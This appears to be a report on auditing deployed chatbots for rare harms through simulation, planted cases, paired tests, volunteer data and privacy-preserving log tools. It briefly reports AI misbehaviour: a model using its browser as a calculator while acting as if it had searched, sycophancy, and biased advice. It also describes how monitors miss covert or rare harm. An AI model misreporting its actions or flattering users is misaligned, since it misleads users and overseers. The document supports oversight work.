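In OpenAI's deployment simulation, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next answer. A grader counts the misbehaviour in these answers, and after the release the researchers repeat the count on real conversations. The forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it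 had run a search. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2.

The researchers also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in 0.003% or more of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic, and found none. That threshold is 30 per million, fifteen times the rate in the running example. They acknowledge that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. They suggest stratified sampling as a remedy, but that again requires guessing.

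The ChatGPT samples excluded the API, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Weighting cannot correct for these exclusions because the excluded traffic had no chance of being selected. An outside researcher can run the same simulation on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that this predicted OpenAI's real rates to within a factor of about three on average. But WildChat includes only people who agreed to have their chats published in return for free access to a chatbot, so it probably leaves out many of those with the most to hide.

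### Planting known cases

A planted-case test measures how many harmful conversations auditors read without recognising them, which none of these methods does. Someone writes synthetic conversations with known faults, puts them into the logs without telling the auditors, and counts how many they find.

Real bombs and guns are rare in luggage, so for years many airports have tested security officers by projecting stored X-ray images of these weapons onto the images of passengers' bags and recording whether the officers notice. Many countries require these tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that flaws in the projected images can make them look unrealistic, which could make the tests less useful. A conversation planted in the logs has the same weakness if its invented user writes tidier sentences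 than real users do.

The proportion of planted cases matters too. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people missed more targets when 2% of the images contained one than when half did. If an auditor plants a fault in every tenth conversation, human reviewers will probably do better in the test than in their ordinary work, where faults are rarer. A model that grades each conversation separately shouldn't have this problem.

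For a broad monitor, the auditor should measure selection and recognition separately:

share of cases found = chance that the monitor selects the case × chance that it recognises the case

A random sample of 250,000 conversations covers 0.25% of the week's traffic. If the auditor scattered 300 planted cases through the full log, the sample would usually contain one or none, which is too few to measure how reliably the audit recognizes them. The auditor has to plant the cases in the sample itself.

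Small tests can be misleading even when the monitor finds everything. *Recall* is the share of real cases that a monitor finds. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording what AI agents do, reports 100% recall for a scanner that removes passwords and similar credentials from the records. The test contained 14 planted credentials. A scanner that misses one credential in five would still have about a 4% chance of finding all 14, so the result is good evidence only that recall is above about 80%. By the same 3/*p* rule, a monitor would have to find all of about 300 cases to show with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 99%. The developers also say they shaped the planted credentials to fit the scanner's rules, so the test could not show whether those rules cover the credentials that agents encounter in practice.

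Planted cases can expose a monitor that misses everything. For *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), researchers generated financial documents for 100 invented companies, each in a clean version and a version with a planted error. The results for the two versions were statistically indistinguishable. The same results would have looked reassuring in real accounts, where nobody knows which documents contain errors.

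Some companies use similar tests. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest checks its labelling model against a "golden set" of posts labelled by its experts, which measures only recognition. OpenAI's staff deliberately try to trigger the monitor for its internal coding agents, and these attempts produced many of the monitor's roughly 1,000 moderate alerts over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported on their own. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they have noticed, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor detects covert harm.

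In principle, an auditor could use planted cases to correct a measured rate. If *r* is the monitor's recall and *f* is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags, then:

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Dobi and colleagues apply this correction when false alarms make up a noticeable part of the measured rate. It is unreliable for very rare harm because a small error in *f* can change the result severalfold. With the classifier from the earlier example, *r* is 90%, *f* is 0.1% and the measured rate is about 1,002 per million, so the formula correctly gives 2 per million. If the auditor estimates *f* as 0.099% instead, the formula gives 13 per million.

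An auditor can plant only faults that somebody has thought of, so it helps to have people who didn't build the monitor write the test cases. For example, a housing adviser might write a conversation in which the assistant wrongly tells a tenant on an old lease to pay for the boiler. If every reviewer passes it, the provider learns that its reviewers can't judge such answers without seeing the lease, and that a larger sample would not have helped.

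## Testing a model from outside with test accounts and volunteers

Only a provider or an operator can sample logs or plant cases in them. Outside auditors, such as journalists, tenants' charities and university researchers, usually have no logs. They can instead send the model their own requests and see whether the answers change with who seems to be asking, or collect the answers that other people received.

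Outside auditors have one advantage, which is that they decide how many test requests seem to come from a small group. A random sample of logs may contain very few of that group's conversations. If a model always treats the group's members differently, a few test requests will show it, however small the group is, but the auditor still has to guess which group to imitate.

### A paired test, step by step

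If several refugees tell a charity that a popular chatbot gave them poor advice about rental deposits, the charity can check with a paired test.

The charity first chooses which trait to vary and how to signal it. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) divides signals into names and other surface markers, writing style, and outright statements. A name can suggest class and ethnicity at once, so the charity states the trait outright.

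The charity then writes two matched requests. Both say that the landlord is keeping the whole deposit and ask what to do. One begins "I came here as a refugee last year" and the other "I moved here for work last year". Both have an opening sentence so that the charity can separate the effect of mentioning refugee status from the effect of adding a sentence. Deposit law is the same for both tenants in this example, so the advice should be too. Before sending anything, the charity also decides to count how many answers leave out the free service that settles deposit disputes. If it chose what to count afterwards, it could pick whatever happened to differ.

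Next, the charity sends each version 100 times, because a model's answers vary by chance. Every request goes into a new chat, and the two versions alternate so that an update to the model affects both equally. Someone who can't see the opening sentences scores the answers. Suppose 12 of the answers to the refugee leave out the free service, compared with 3 of the others. With *p* and *q* as the two shares and *n* as the number of requests per version, the 95% margin of error is:

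margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + *q*(1 − *q*) / *n*)

The gap is 9 percentage points and the margin of error is about 7, so the true gap is probably between 2 and 16 points. If the opening sentence made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3% of the time.

That looks convincing if the charity tested only refugees, but the evidence is much weaker if it tested twenty traits and this was the biggest gap. With the usual 5% threshold and twenty independent tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one trait will seem to matter when none does. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This lowers it to 0.25%, and the refugee result no longer meets it. The charity can then repeat that one comparison with 400 new requests per version. If the rates hold, the split will be 48 to 12, which chance would produce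 only a few times in a million.

The same caution applies to CrowdStrike's most striking result for DeepSeek's R1.

Abeliuk and colleagues ran their own test with Chilean names that suggested different genders and social classes. Each request gave the user's name and asked for advice in one of nine areas. Across all areas, the differences between groups were small and mostly not significant. They were largest in advice about employment, where GPT-4o mini's answers to users with high-status names were about half a standard deviation more positive in tone. An AI judge also rated those answers as more helpful. Another model, Qwen-2.5, was more positive towards users with low-status names, so an auditor can't assume that two models favour the same group. Abeliuk and colleagues did not correct for making comparisons across all the areas, models and measures together, so some of these differences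 may be due to chance.

### Choosing the most useful requests

Sending a few hundred requests per comparison soon becomes expensive if the auditor has many groups to test and repeats the tests after every update. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of requests by choosing each batch based on the answers so far.

Their method is for models that give scores, such as a program that rates comments for toxicity. They measure how often the model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. If it did so 90% of the time for comments about one group and 76% for comments about another, the gap would be 0.14. The audit goes like this:

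1. Send the model a small, balanced set of texts and record its scores.
2. Train two small language models to imitate those scores within a set tolerance. Train one to make the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible.
3. Treat the two results as the upper and lower limits for the true gap. If they are close enough, stop and take the midpoint.
4. Otherwise, send the texts on which the two imitators disagree most, and repeat.

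The researchers compared this with stratified sampling on two tasks, running each method 20 times. The first task used a toxicity model they had trained to be biased, with a gap of about 0.14. In the second, GPT-4.1-mini guessed people's occupations from short biographies, and the gap between men and women was about 0.02 to 0.045.

| Task | Average error allowed | Requests with the new method | Requests with stratified sampling |
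|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Toxic comments | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Occupations | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Occupations | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The forty-fold saving in the first row comes from a model with a large, planted bias. The five-fold saving on GPT-4.1-mini is probably a better guide to commercial models, but on that model the method did worse than ordinary sampling for the first 100 to 120 requests. The last row means little, because an auditor who sent no requests and guessed that the gap was zero would be within 0.05 of the true value.

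The method also needs a large pool of texts with known correct answers and group labels. Hartmann and colleagues had about 50,000 for each task. Nobody has such a pool for refugees' questions about deposits, and advice has no built-in score, so the charity would need to build the pool and a way to score answers. The method saves requests but takes a lot of computing, because the auditor retrains the imitators after every batch.

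### Testing the app instead of the API

Auditors like to use the model API because software can send it thousands of requests. But most people use an app, which adds its own instructions, tools and memory. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions through the app and the API to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used new accounts, turned memory off and submitted both copies of each question within seconds of each other.

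The models averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the apps. The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, where Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points worse in the app. The researchers then gave the API models copies of the apps' system prompts that had circulated online, but the average gap barely changed. They couldn't confirm that each app and API ran exactly the same model, so the cause remains unclear. Whatever the cause, an auditor who tests only through the API can miss a fault that people encounter in the app.

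Testing the app is slow. Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent at most 150 requests every three hours, partly to avoid looking like a bot. At that pace, the charity's 800 repeat requests would take about 16 hours.

An outsider may not be able to open an account. To get the wrong boiler answer from the housing association's assistant, the auditor would need the login of a resident of the old building.

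### Why invented users fall short

A new test account has no history, but many chatbots now remember their users. To test how much a user's history changes the answers, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 questions into their own accounts and send back the answers. They compared these answers with those from the API, which had no information about a user. They also simulated users by adding either a written profile or somebody's old conversations to the question.

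The models without user information included Tesla in 93% of their lists of five recommended companies and Patagonia in 91%. In real accounts, the figures were 35% and 37%. The models' answers varied more in real accounts for all nine questions that asked for recommendations. On a medical question with four possible answers, the models gave all four across real accounts, including some that never appeared in the API test.

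Memory may not explain all of this difference, because the real users were also using the app, and the later comparison found gaps between apps and APIs even with memory off. The researchers had also chosen knowledge and ethics questions on which the models already gave varying answers. The study still shows that testing through the API can poorly reflect what people receive.

The simulated users were only a partial substitute for real ones. Those with written profiles often got even more varied answers than the real users did, but that doesn't mean the two groups got the same answers. A written profile contains only what its author thought to include, so the model that learned to exploit people who liked red would pass a test in which no profile mentioned a colour.

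A test account can build up its own history. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days around the 2024 US election. They invented 14 people and gave each one 80 accounts. GPT-4o read the posts and decided what that person would like or follow. Twenty of the 80 accounts displayed the person's basic profile, while the other 60 appeared to differ in age, gender or location. All 80 accounts had the same instructions for behaviour, so the researchers could isolate X's response to the profile.

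On average, changing the profile made almost no difference to what X recommended. But the effects varied between the 14 people, sometimes in opposite directions, and about twice as many were significant as chance would predict. The average alone would have hidden this variation. Perhaps half of the significant effects were due to chance, though, and the study can't show which ones.

An auditor can also test a model using volunteers' real chat histories. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* recorded two weeks of chatbot use by 38 people, then asked several models for personal advice with and without this context. Adding a memory profile drawn from a person's chats increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1. This is a paired test that varies whether the model has a real person's history.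 It can detect the effects of details that an auditor would not have invented, but only for the kinds of people who took part, and these 38 were all American college students.

### Calls to audit real conversations

These results have led several researchers to argue that audits should involve real users. Wang, Ho and Koyejo want companies to explain how personalisation works and to give researchers anonymised user profiles, or synthetic ones that resemble them, which auditors could use to build realistic test accounts. Abeliuk and colleagues call for a collection of real conversations labelled with details about the users, and for model rankings that show how much answer quality depends on who is asking. Their experiment shows that names can matter, but it used invented requests and single messages, so it doesn't test whether the proposed collection would reveal more.

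Cha (2026) goes further in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, a position paper with no new data. Cha argues that auditors wrongly assume that they can define harm in advance, that everyone in a group experiences it alike, and that it stays the same over time. For example, someone might enjoy recommendations for food from their own culture but later find them stereotyped. Cha proposes letting users mark a harmful moment during the conversation, explain it if they wish, and influence how the chatbot treats them afterwards. They could also adopt or reject descriptions written by other users, so that members of minorities wouldn't have to explain every problem themselves.

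Such marks could catch offensive or upsetting answers that look harmless to a reviewer. But Cha limits the argument to harms that users can identify and report, which excludes the incorrect answers about boilers. Cha also acknowledges that the company receiving the marks could ignore them.

### Volunteers who compare notes

People who ask for the same thing at the same time can find differences that none of them would notice alone. In September 2025, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups tested the grocery delivery company Instacart this way. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how volunteers joined a video call, chose the same store, put the same 18 to 20 products in their baskets and took screenshots of the prices without buying anything. The organisers ran four tests online and a fifth with everyone in one conference room.

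Of the products tested, 74% had more than one price, and for those the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. In one Washington store, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Each price looked ordinary on its own, so the experiment could be detected only by comparing what different shoppers saw.

The 437 participants provided only 193 usable sets of screenshots, because many had missed a product or chosen the wrong size. The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart, which fits the company's explanation that it assigned prices at random. But the sample was too small to rule out a link for a rare group. Each test averaged about 39 shoppers with usable screenshots. A sample of that size has an 86% chance of including someone from a price group containing 5% of customers, but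 only a 4% chance if the group contains one customer in a thousand.

The publicity led Instacart to announce on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after publication, that it was ending the price tests. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* notes that retailers and brands could still test different discounts. Instacart had told the researchers that brands may use data on customers' behaviour to set those discounts, so the tests most likely to involve targeting could continue.

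In a coordinated test of a chatbot, every volunteer has to ask the question several times in new chats, because the chatbot may answer the same person differently each time. A test of egg prices doesn't need this step, because each shopper sees one price.

### Finding volunteers from the right group

Volunteers can also share their past conversations. ChatGPT lets users download their full history, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected data from 300 people who had requested theirs under European data protection law. Other volunteers log the advertisements that ChatGPT shows them.

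Recruiting volunteers at random doesn't work for a rare harm. In the running example, 500 random volunteers would have only about a 1% chance of including one of the week's 200 victims among 10 million users. A 95% chance would require about 150,000 volunteers, as many users as an auditor with logs would have to sample. Volunteers' full histories help if the fault lasts. If it harmed a different 200 people every week for a year, 500 volunteers would have about a 40% chance of including a victim, but someone would need to search 260,000 conversations to find what would probably be a single case.

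If the auditor suspects a particular group of 20,000 people that contains all 200 victims, 300 volunteers from that group are enough for a 95% chance of including at least one victim. Recruitment therefore has to start with a suspicion and with an organisation that knows the people concerned. For example, a support group helped to supply the chats for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Auditors can also use donated conversations to check whether providers have fixed a known harm. *DelusionEval* (2026) turned transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals into 677 test conversations and found that newer models still showed some of the same behaviour.

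Even within the right group, people who donate their chat histories may differ from those who don't. Of the 2,884 established ChatGPT users invited to one study, 767 completed it and donated their histories (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 2026). In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), users of the chatbot service Character.AI were more likely to donate if they were single, had used chatbots for longer or had shared more about themselves with chatbots. People ashamed of having followed a chatbot's advice may be the least willing to share it.

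### Detection, terms of service and other people's privacy

A provider that recognised a test account could give it better answers than it gives other users. None of these studies caught a provider doing so, but companies do look for automated accounts. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in five commercial AI products, required researchers to log in by hand and complete bot checks to avoid being locked out. Morosini and colleagues added human-like delays and matched each account's internet address to its supposed location, yet X could still lock accounts until they verified an email address. An auditor can check for special treatment by asking a few volunteers to put the same questions to their ordinary accounts. If the volunteers consistently get worse answers, the test accounts don't reliably show what ordinary users receive.

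Terms of service may forbid automated use of an app, even for research. Morosini and colleagues cite a 2018 US court decision that they interpret as allowing researchers to break such terms, and they had a law clinic check their plans. That decision gives little protection to a small charity in another country, and a company can close an account even if its owner has broken no law. Volunteers can avoid automation by typing questions into their own accounts, but the test will be much smaller.

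Donated chats raise a harder problem because they contain information about people who never agreed to take part. A donor may have asked about a sister's pregnancy or pasted in a colleague's email. Researchers can reduce the exposure by removing identifying details. For *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), 36 students donated their complete ChatGPT histories, which the researchers anonymised before anyone read them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in four countries, with generic labels in place of names and locations. But a sister may still be recognisable from the rest of the story, and removing details can also hide the fault. If the forty tenants donated their chats and software replaced every address with the word "location", a researcher could not see that all the wrong answers came from the same building.

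## Usage logs that protect privacy, and what they hide

Providers have far more conversations than volunteers could donate, but they can't simply give them to auditors. Some have built tools that reduce a log to a list of topics and counts, which people can study without reading anyone's chats. Tools that sort conversations by similarity might also help auditors find groups nobody had thought of.

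The best documented of these tools is Anthropic's Clio, which the company has renamed Anthropic Insights.

### From conversations to topics

The 2024 version of Clio, as Tamkin and colleagues describe it, processed a sample of conversations in five steps:

1. A small Claude model read each conversation and answered set questions about it, such as what the user had asked for. Its instructions told it to use at most two sentences and to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns.
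2. Another program turned each answer into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. A standard method called k-means then grouped similar answers into clusters.
3. Clio dropped every cluster that had too few conversations or too few accounts. This cut-off is the *minimum group size*, the number of users or conversations below which a privacy-protecting system drops a category.
4. A larger Claude model read 50 answers from each remaining cluster and 50 similar answers from outside it, then wrote a title and a two-sentence summary.
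5. A Claude model scored each summary for privacy, and Clio removed any that contained private information.

Tamkin and colleagues' definition of private information includes anything that could identify one person, a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, about 10% contained such information. This fell to about 1.5% after the first step, and none of the final cluster summaries contained any. A Claude model did the scoring, and it had been right on 98% of 1,237 examples with known answers.

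Reviewers compared 200 conversations with the short answers Clio produced in its first step and judged 96% of the answers accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the model left out some of the user's requests. The researchers then tested Clio's sorting on 19,476 invented chats in 15 languages, covering 20 broad topics. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was lower, at 84%, on a second set about harmful subjects, perhaps partly because Claude had been reluctant to write realistic examples.

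Topics in the first set averaged nearly a thousand chats each, so the test shows that Clio can sort large topics, but not whether it would keep a group of forty separate. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", and that it can't prove that a pattern is absent.

### How a small group drops out

Suppose Anthropic ran Clio on the housing association's traffic, which Anthropic's research runs of Clio exclude. For each of the forty tenants, the first step might produce "The user asked who pays for a boiler repair." That sentence omits the building, and it omits the answer because this step summarizes the user's request. The forty conversations would join all the other boiler questions in one large cluster, whose summary would look ordinary. Clio doesn't support analysis by location, so an analyst couldn't split the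 cluster by building.

An analyst could instead ask the tool what the assistant said about who pays. The forty tenants might then form their own cluster, since only they were told to pay, but it could be too small to keep. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, a study of Google's Gemini, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) dropped every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations. That rule would remove the forty tenants' cluster even though the tool had separated it.

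A minimum cluster size can remove many topics while barely changing the usual measures of quality. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 invented conversations and checked whether they appeared in the cluster summaries. When the summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters with planted strings leaked at least one. Mehta then set a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and used software to remove anything that looked like a personal detail. None of the planted strings leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

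The minimum must have removed all 22 missing clusters, because the software only edited text. Judging by their share of the planted strings, those clusters held about 7% of the conversations. The score for similarity within clusters rose slightly, from 0.653 to 0.662. A provider that tracked coverage and this score would have thought the results nearly complete, although 41% of the clusters were missing. The proportions in a real log may be quite different.

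Sampling makes the problem worse. A pattern has to make up about *m*/*n* of all traffic to form a cluster of *m* conversations in a sample of *n*. With a minimum cluster size of 50 and a sample of 250,000, that is 200 per million, a hundred times the rate in the running example. The tool would have to process 25 million conversations, a quarter of that week's traffic, to collect 50 of the 200 harmful ones. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost of a run at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, or about $12,000 for 25 million. A large provider could afford that, but the harmful conversations would still have to end up in the same cluster.

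Counting the answers to a fixed question can detect rarer events than clustering can. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic used the tool on 250,000 conversations from one week and found requests that broke its election rules in about 0.002% of them, or roughly five. A count that small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6 to 47 per million. Anthropic could count these requests only because it had already decided what broke the rules.

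### The version without a minimum

Anthropic uses a different version of Clio in safety investigations to find accounts that break the rules and act against them, so staff can trace its results to accounts. A minimum group size would get in the way of this work, so this version keeps small clusters. It also skips the final privacy check. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that this version protects people by limiting who can read the results, rather than by limiting what they contain, as the research version does.

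Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases of abuse that Clio helped to find:

- Many automated accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic.
- Many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play.
- Several accounts with heavy traffic were reselling access to Claude.

In the first case, no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so checking each conversation separately would have found nothing. This is good evidence that clustering can reveal harm that other monitors miss. But all three cases were large or coordinated, and a few dozen unconnected people who receive bad advice are very different from a network of automated accounts.

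Even without the minimum, a small group might not get its own cluster. The number of clusters depends on a setting that Anthropic adjusts to the size of the sample. Tamkin and colleagues keep the exact values secret, because someone could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

Staff can improve the odds by filtering the conversations first. Before the 2024 US elections, they ran Clio only on conversations that Claude had identified as being about American politics. With a similar filter for boiler repairs, the forty would make up about 4% of the filtered conversations if a tenth of the association's other tenants had also asked about a boiler. As with stratified sampling, though, someone has to choose the subject.

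Clio's comparison of Anthropic's classifiers with a second model's judgement is closer to what an auditor needs, because it tested Anthropic's own systems for faults. Besides under-flagging role-play, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. An auditor could check the accuracy of Claude's answers in the same way, if the second model had the facts to judge them.

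### What outside researchers received

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude usage. The groups were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data (Anthropic, 2026).

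Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR studied about 250,000 from Claude Code, a programming tool. All the conversations took place in April and May 2026. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) confirms that none came from Team, Enterprise or API customers, so the housing association's assistant would again have been left out.

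The researchers wrote their questions and tried them out on WildChat, the public collection of conversations. Anthropic then ran the final versions on Claude data, and the researchers received descriptions of clusters and counts but no conversations. Before handing over the results, Anthropic's staff read every cluster description and removed or edited a few:

| Study | Clusters removed or edited | Share of conversations in those clusters |
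|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic shared most of the clusters about misuse but held back descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. It told the researchers why it changed each cluster, and its contracts gave it no veto over inconvenient findings. The Oxford figures leave out one question, which Anthropic withdrew because bad wording had probably produced misleading clusters. None of the percentages include clusters that the tool had already dropped for being too small, so they understate how much was missing.

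Stanford found that in more than half of the conversations, people had given Claude work that affected others or would be hard to undo. This was most likely when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. A mistake in such advice could be expensive even if only a few people received it.

The pilot also showed how hard it is to check a cluster without reading its conversations. An auditor who found a cluster called "incorrect advice about repairs" wouldn't know whether the advice was incorrect. If a question asks for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will supply one even when nothing went wrong, so Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable". Anthropic also warns that cluster descriptions sometimes exaggerate safety problems, partly because the tool's instructions favour clusters that clearly describe harm.

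### The group that an audit needs to see

Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the pilot's clusters. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit, with more available. It identified nobody, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project whose distinctive features appeared in the cluster's description. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy violation, because many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially" in future studies. A higher minimum would make such links less likely but would also hide more small groups.

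The lab tested the data against Anthropic's privacy threat model, which lists the harms that a release must avoid. One is "small-group disclosure", attributing a fact to the members of a small, identifiable group. Anthropic's example is learning something sensitive about the members of one recognisable local congregation. An audit for narrowly targeted outputs looks for facts of this kind, such as that an assistant gives bad immigration advice to the members of one congregation.

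Anthropic has good reason to protect the privacy of small groups. A report that forty households in a named building had no heating would reveal something about every family there. An auditor could sometimes report the fault without identifying the group, for instance by saying that an assistant relied on out-of-date lease terms, but somebody would have to see the small cluster first.

In the threat model, the size at which a group becomes too small depends on how sensitive the subject is. Narrowing a cluster to twenty people who like swimming is less serious than narrowing it to twenty people who want advice on ending a relationship. This makes sense for privacy but is a problem for an audit, because bad advice often does the most damage on sensitive subjects.

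A reader can sometimes work out a figure that has been left out. If a cluster has 100 conversations, and the published figures put 70% at low frustration and 29% at medium, the remaining conversation must have been at high frustration. Anthropic accepts this as long as it doesn't expose a person, a small group or an organisation. An auditor could use the same subtraction to count the omitted conversations, but would still not know what happened in them.

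Researchers disagree about whether Clio's protections are strong enough. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that private details from a user's chat could leak through all of those protections in a local copy of the system. Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk, commented on how feasible such a leak was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Annamalai and colleagues doubt these measures will be enough without a formal guarantee, and they don't think the Imperial audit settles the question.

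### A formal guarantee and its price

Clio relies on language models to follow privacy instructions, and a future model may follow them less well. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool, built at Google, whose privacy guarantee doesn't depend on a model's behaviour. It uses *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that published results barely change when one person's data is added or removed.

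Let *M* be the program that produces the results, *x* and *x*′ two logs that differ by one record, and *E* any set of possible results. Then:

probability that *M*(*x*) is in *E* ≤ exp(ε) × probability that *M*(*x*′) is in *E* + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. When ε is 1, adding or removing a record can make a given result at most about 2.7 times as likely. The other parameter, δ (delta), is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. When δ is 0, the limit always holds.

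Urania follows the outline of Clio but adds random noise at each point where the log could affect the published summary:

1. It calculates the centres of the clusters with added noise, then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
2. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any whose noisy size is below a threshold.
3. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200, and the program adds noise to the keyword totals.
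4. A language model writes a summary from the most common keywords, without seeing any of the conversations.

Each noisy step has its own ε, and these add up to the total privacy budget. Liu and colleagues tested several budgets on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They treated the topics from a simplified, non-private version of Clio as the correct answer and measured how many of them Urania also found.

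| ε for clusters | ε for keywords | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | 90.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 72.3% |
| 8 | 4 | 46.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 27.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 7.8% |

Across the four private settings, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Between the first two, the count fell by only 11%, but the share of topics found fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering method systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. Losing the unusual ones first would be the worst outcome for an audit of small groups.

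Even the strictest setting gives a fairly loose privacy guarantee. Cluster sizes and the keyword list each added 1 to ε, bringing the total to 5, and exp(5) is about 148.

The surviving summaries could also be vague. One user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The non-private tool filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The researchers suggest that the keyword list may not have included "Russian". An auditor studying how a chatbot treats Russian speakers would have found nothing to follow up from Urania's label.

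An AI judge nevertheless rated Urania's summaries above the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues think the judge may have scored broad summaries as if they were comprehensive, and that people might be more likely to notice the lost detail. The judge's favourable ratings, like Mehta's similarity score, did not show that topics were missing.

A larger log makes it easier to combine strong privacy with useful results, because the same noise affects a bigger cluster less. Tucker-Ray and colleagues used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people had created or edited images with Gemini. Their total ε was at most 0.04, far stricter than any setting in the original test, yet they obtained about 800 clusters, some as specific as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores". They did this without looking at any user's images or prompts, but they were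 studying popular uses rather than rare faults.

Both Urania studies protect one conversation at a time. Someone with fifty conversations gets a weaker guarantee, since all fifty can affect the results. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, proposes a method for user-level privacy, which protects everything a person has written. The provider fixes a list of concepts before opening the log. For each user, it adds up how much their records concern each concept and scales the total down if it exceeds a set limit. It then adds noise and publishes the leading concepts.

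Because the list stays the same, a provider could track one concept from month to month, which is difficult with clusters that change on every run. But the method can't report a harm that isn't on the list, and a rare harm is unlikely to be among the leading concepts.

### How few people the mathematics can hide

User-level differential privacy limits what anyone can detect from published results. Suppose an auditor has a test that raises an alarm when the results look suspicious. If the log contains no victims, the chance of an alarm is the test's false-alarm rate, *f*. Adding one victim's data can multiply that chance by at most exp(ε), and adding a second victim's data can multiply it by exp(ε) again. With δ at zero, the limit for *k* victims is:

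detection rate ≤ exp(*k* × ε) × *f*

The table shows the limit when ε is 1 and the test raises a false alarm 1% of the time.

| Victims | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 5 or more | The formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit |

If a problem harms three people, even the best possible test would miss it at least four times in five, because results that reliably revealed a group that small would break the privacy guarantee.

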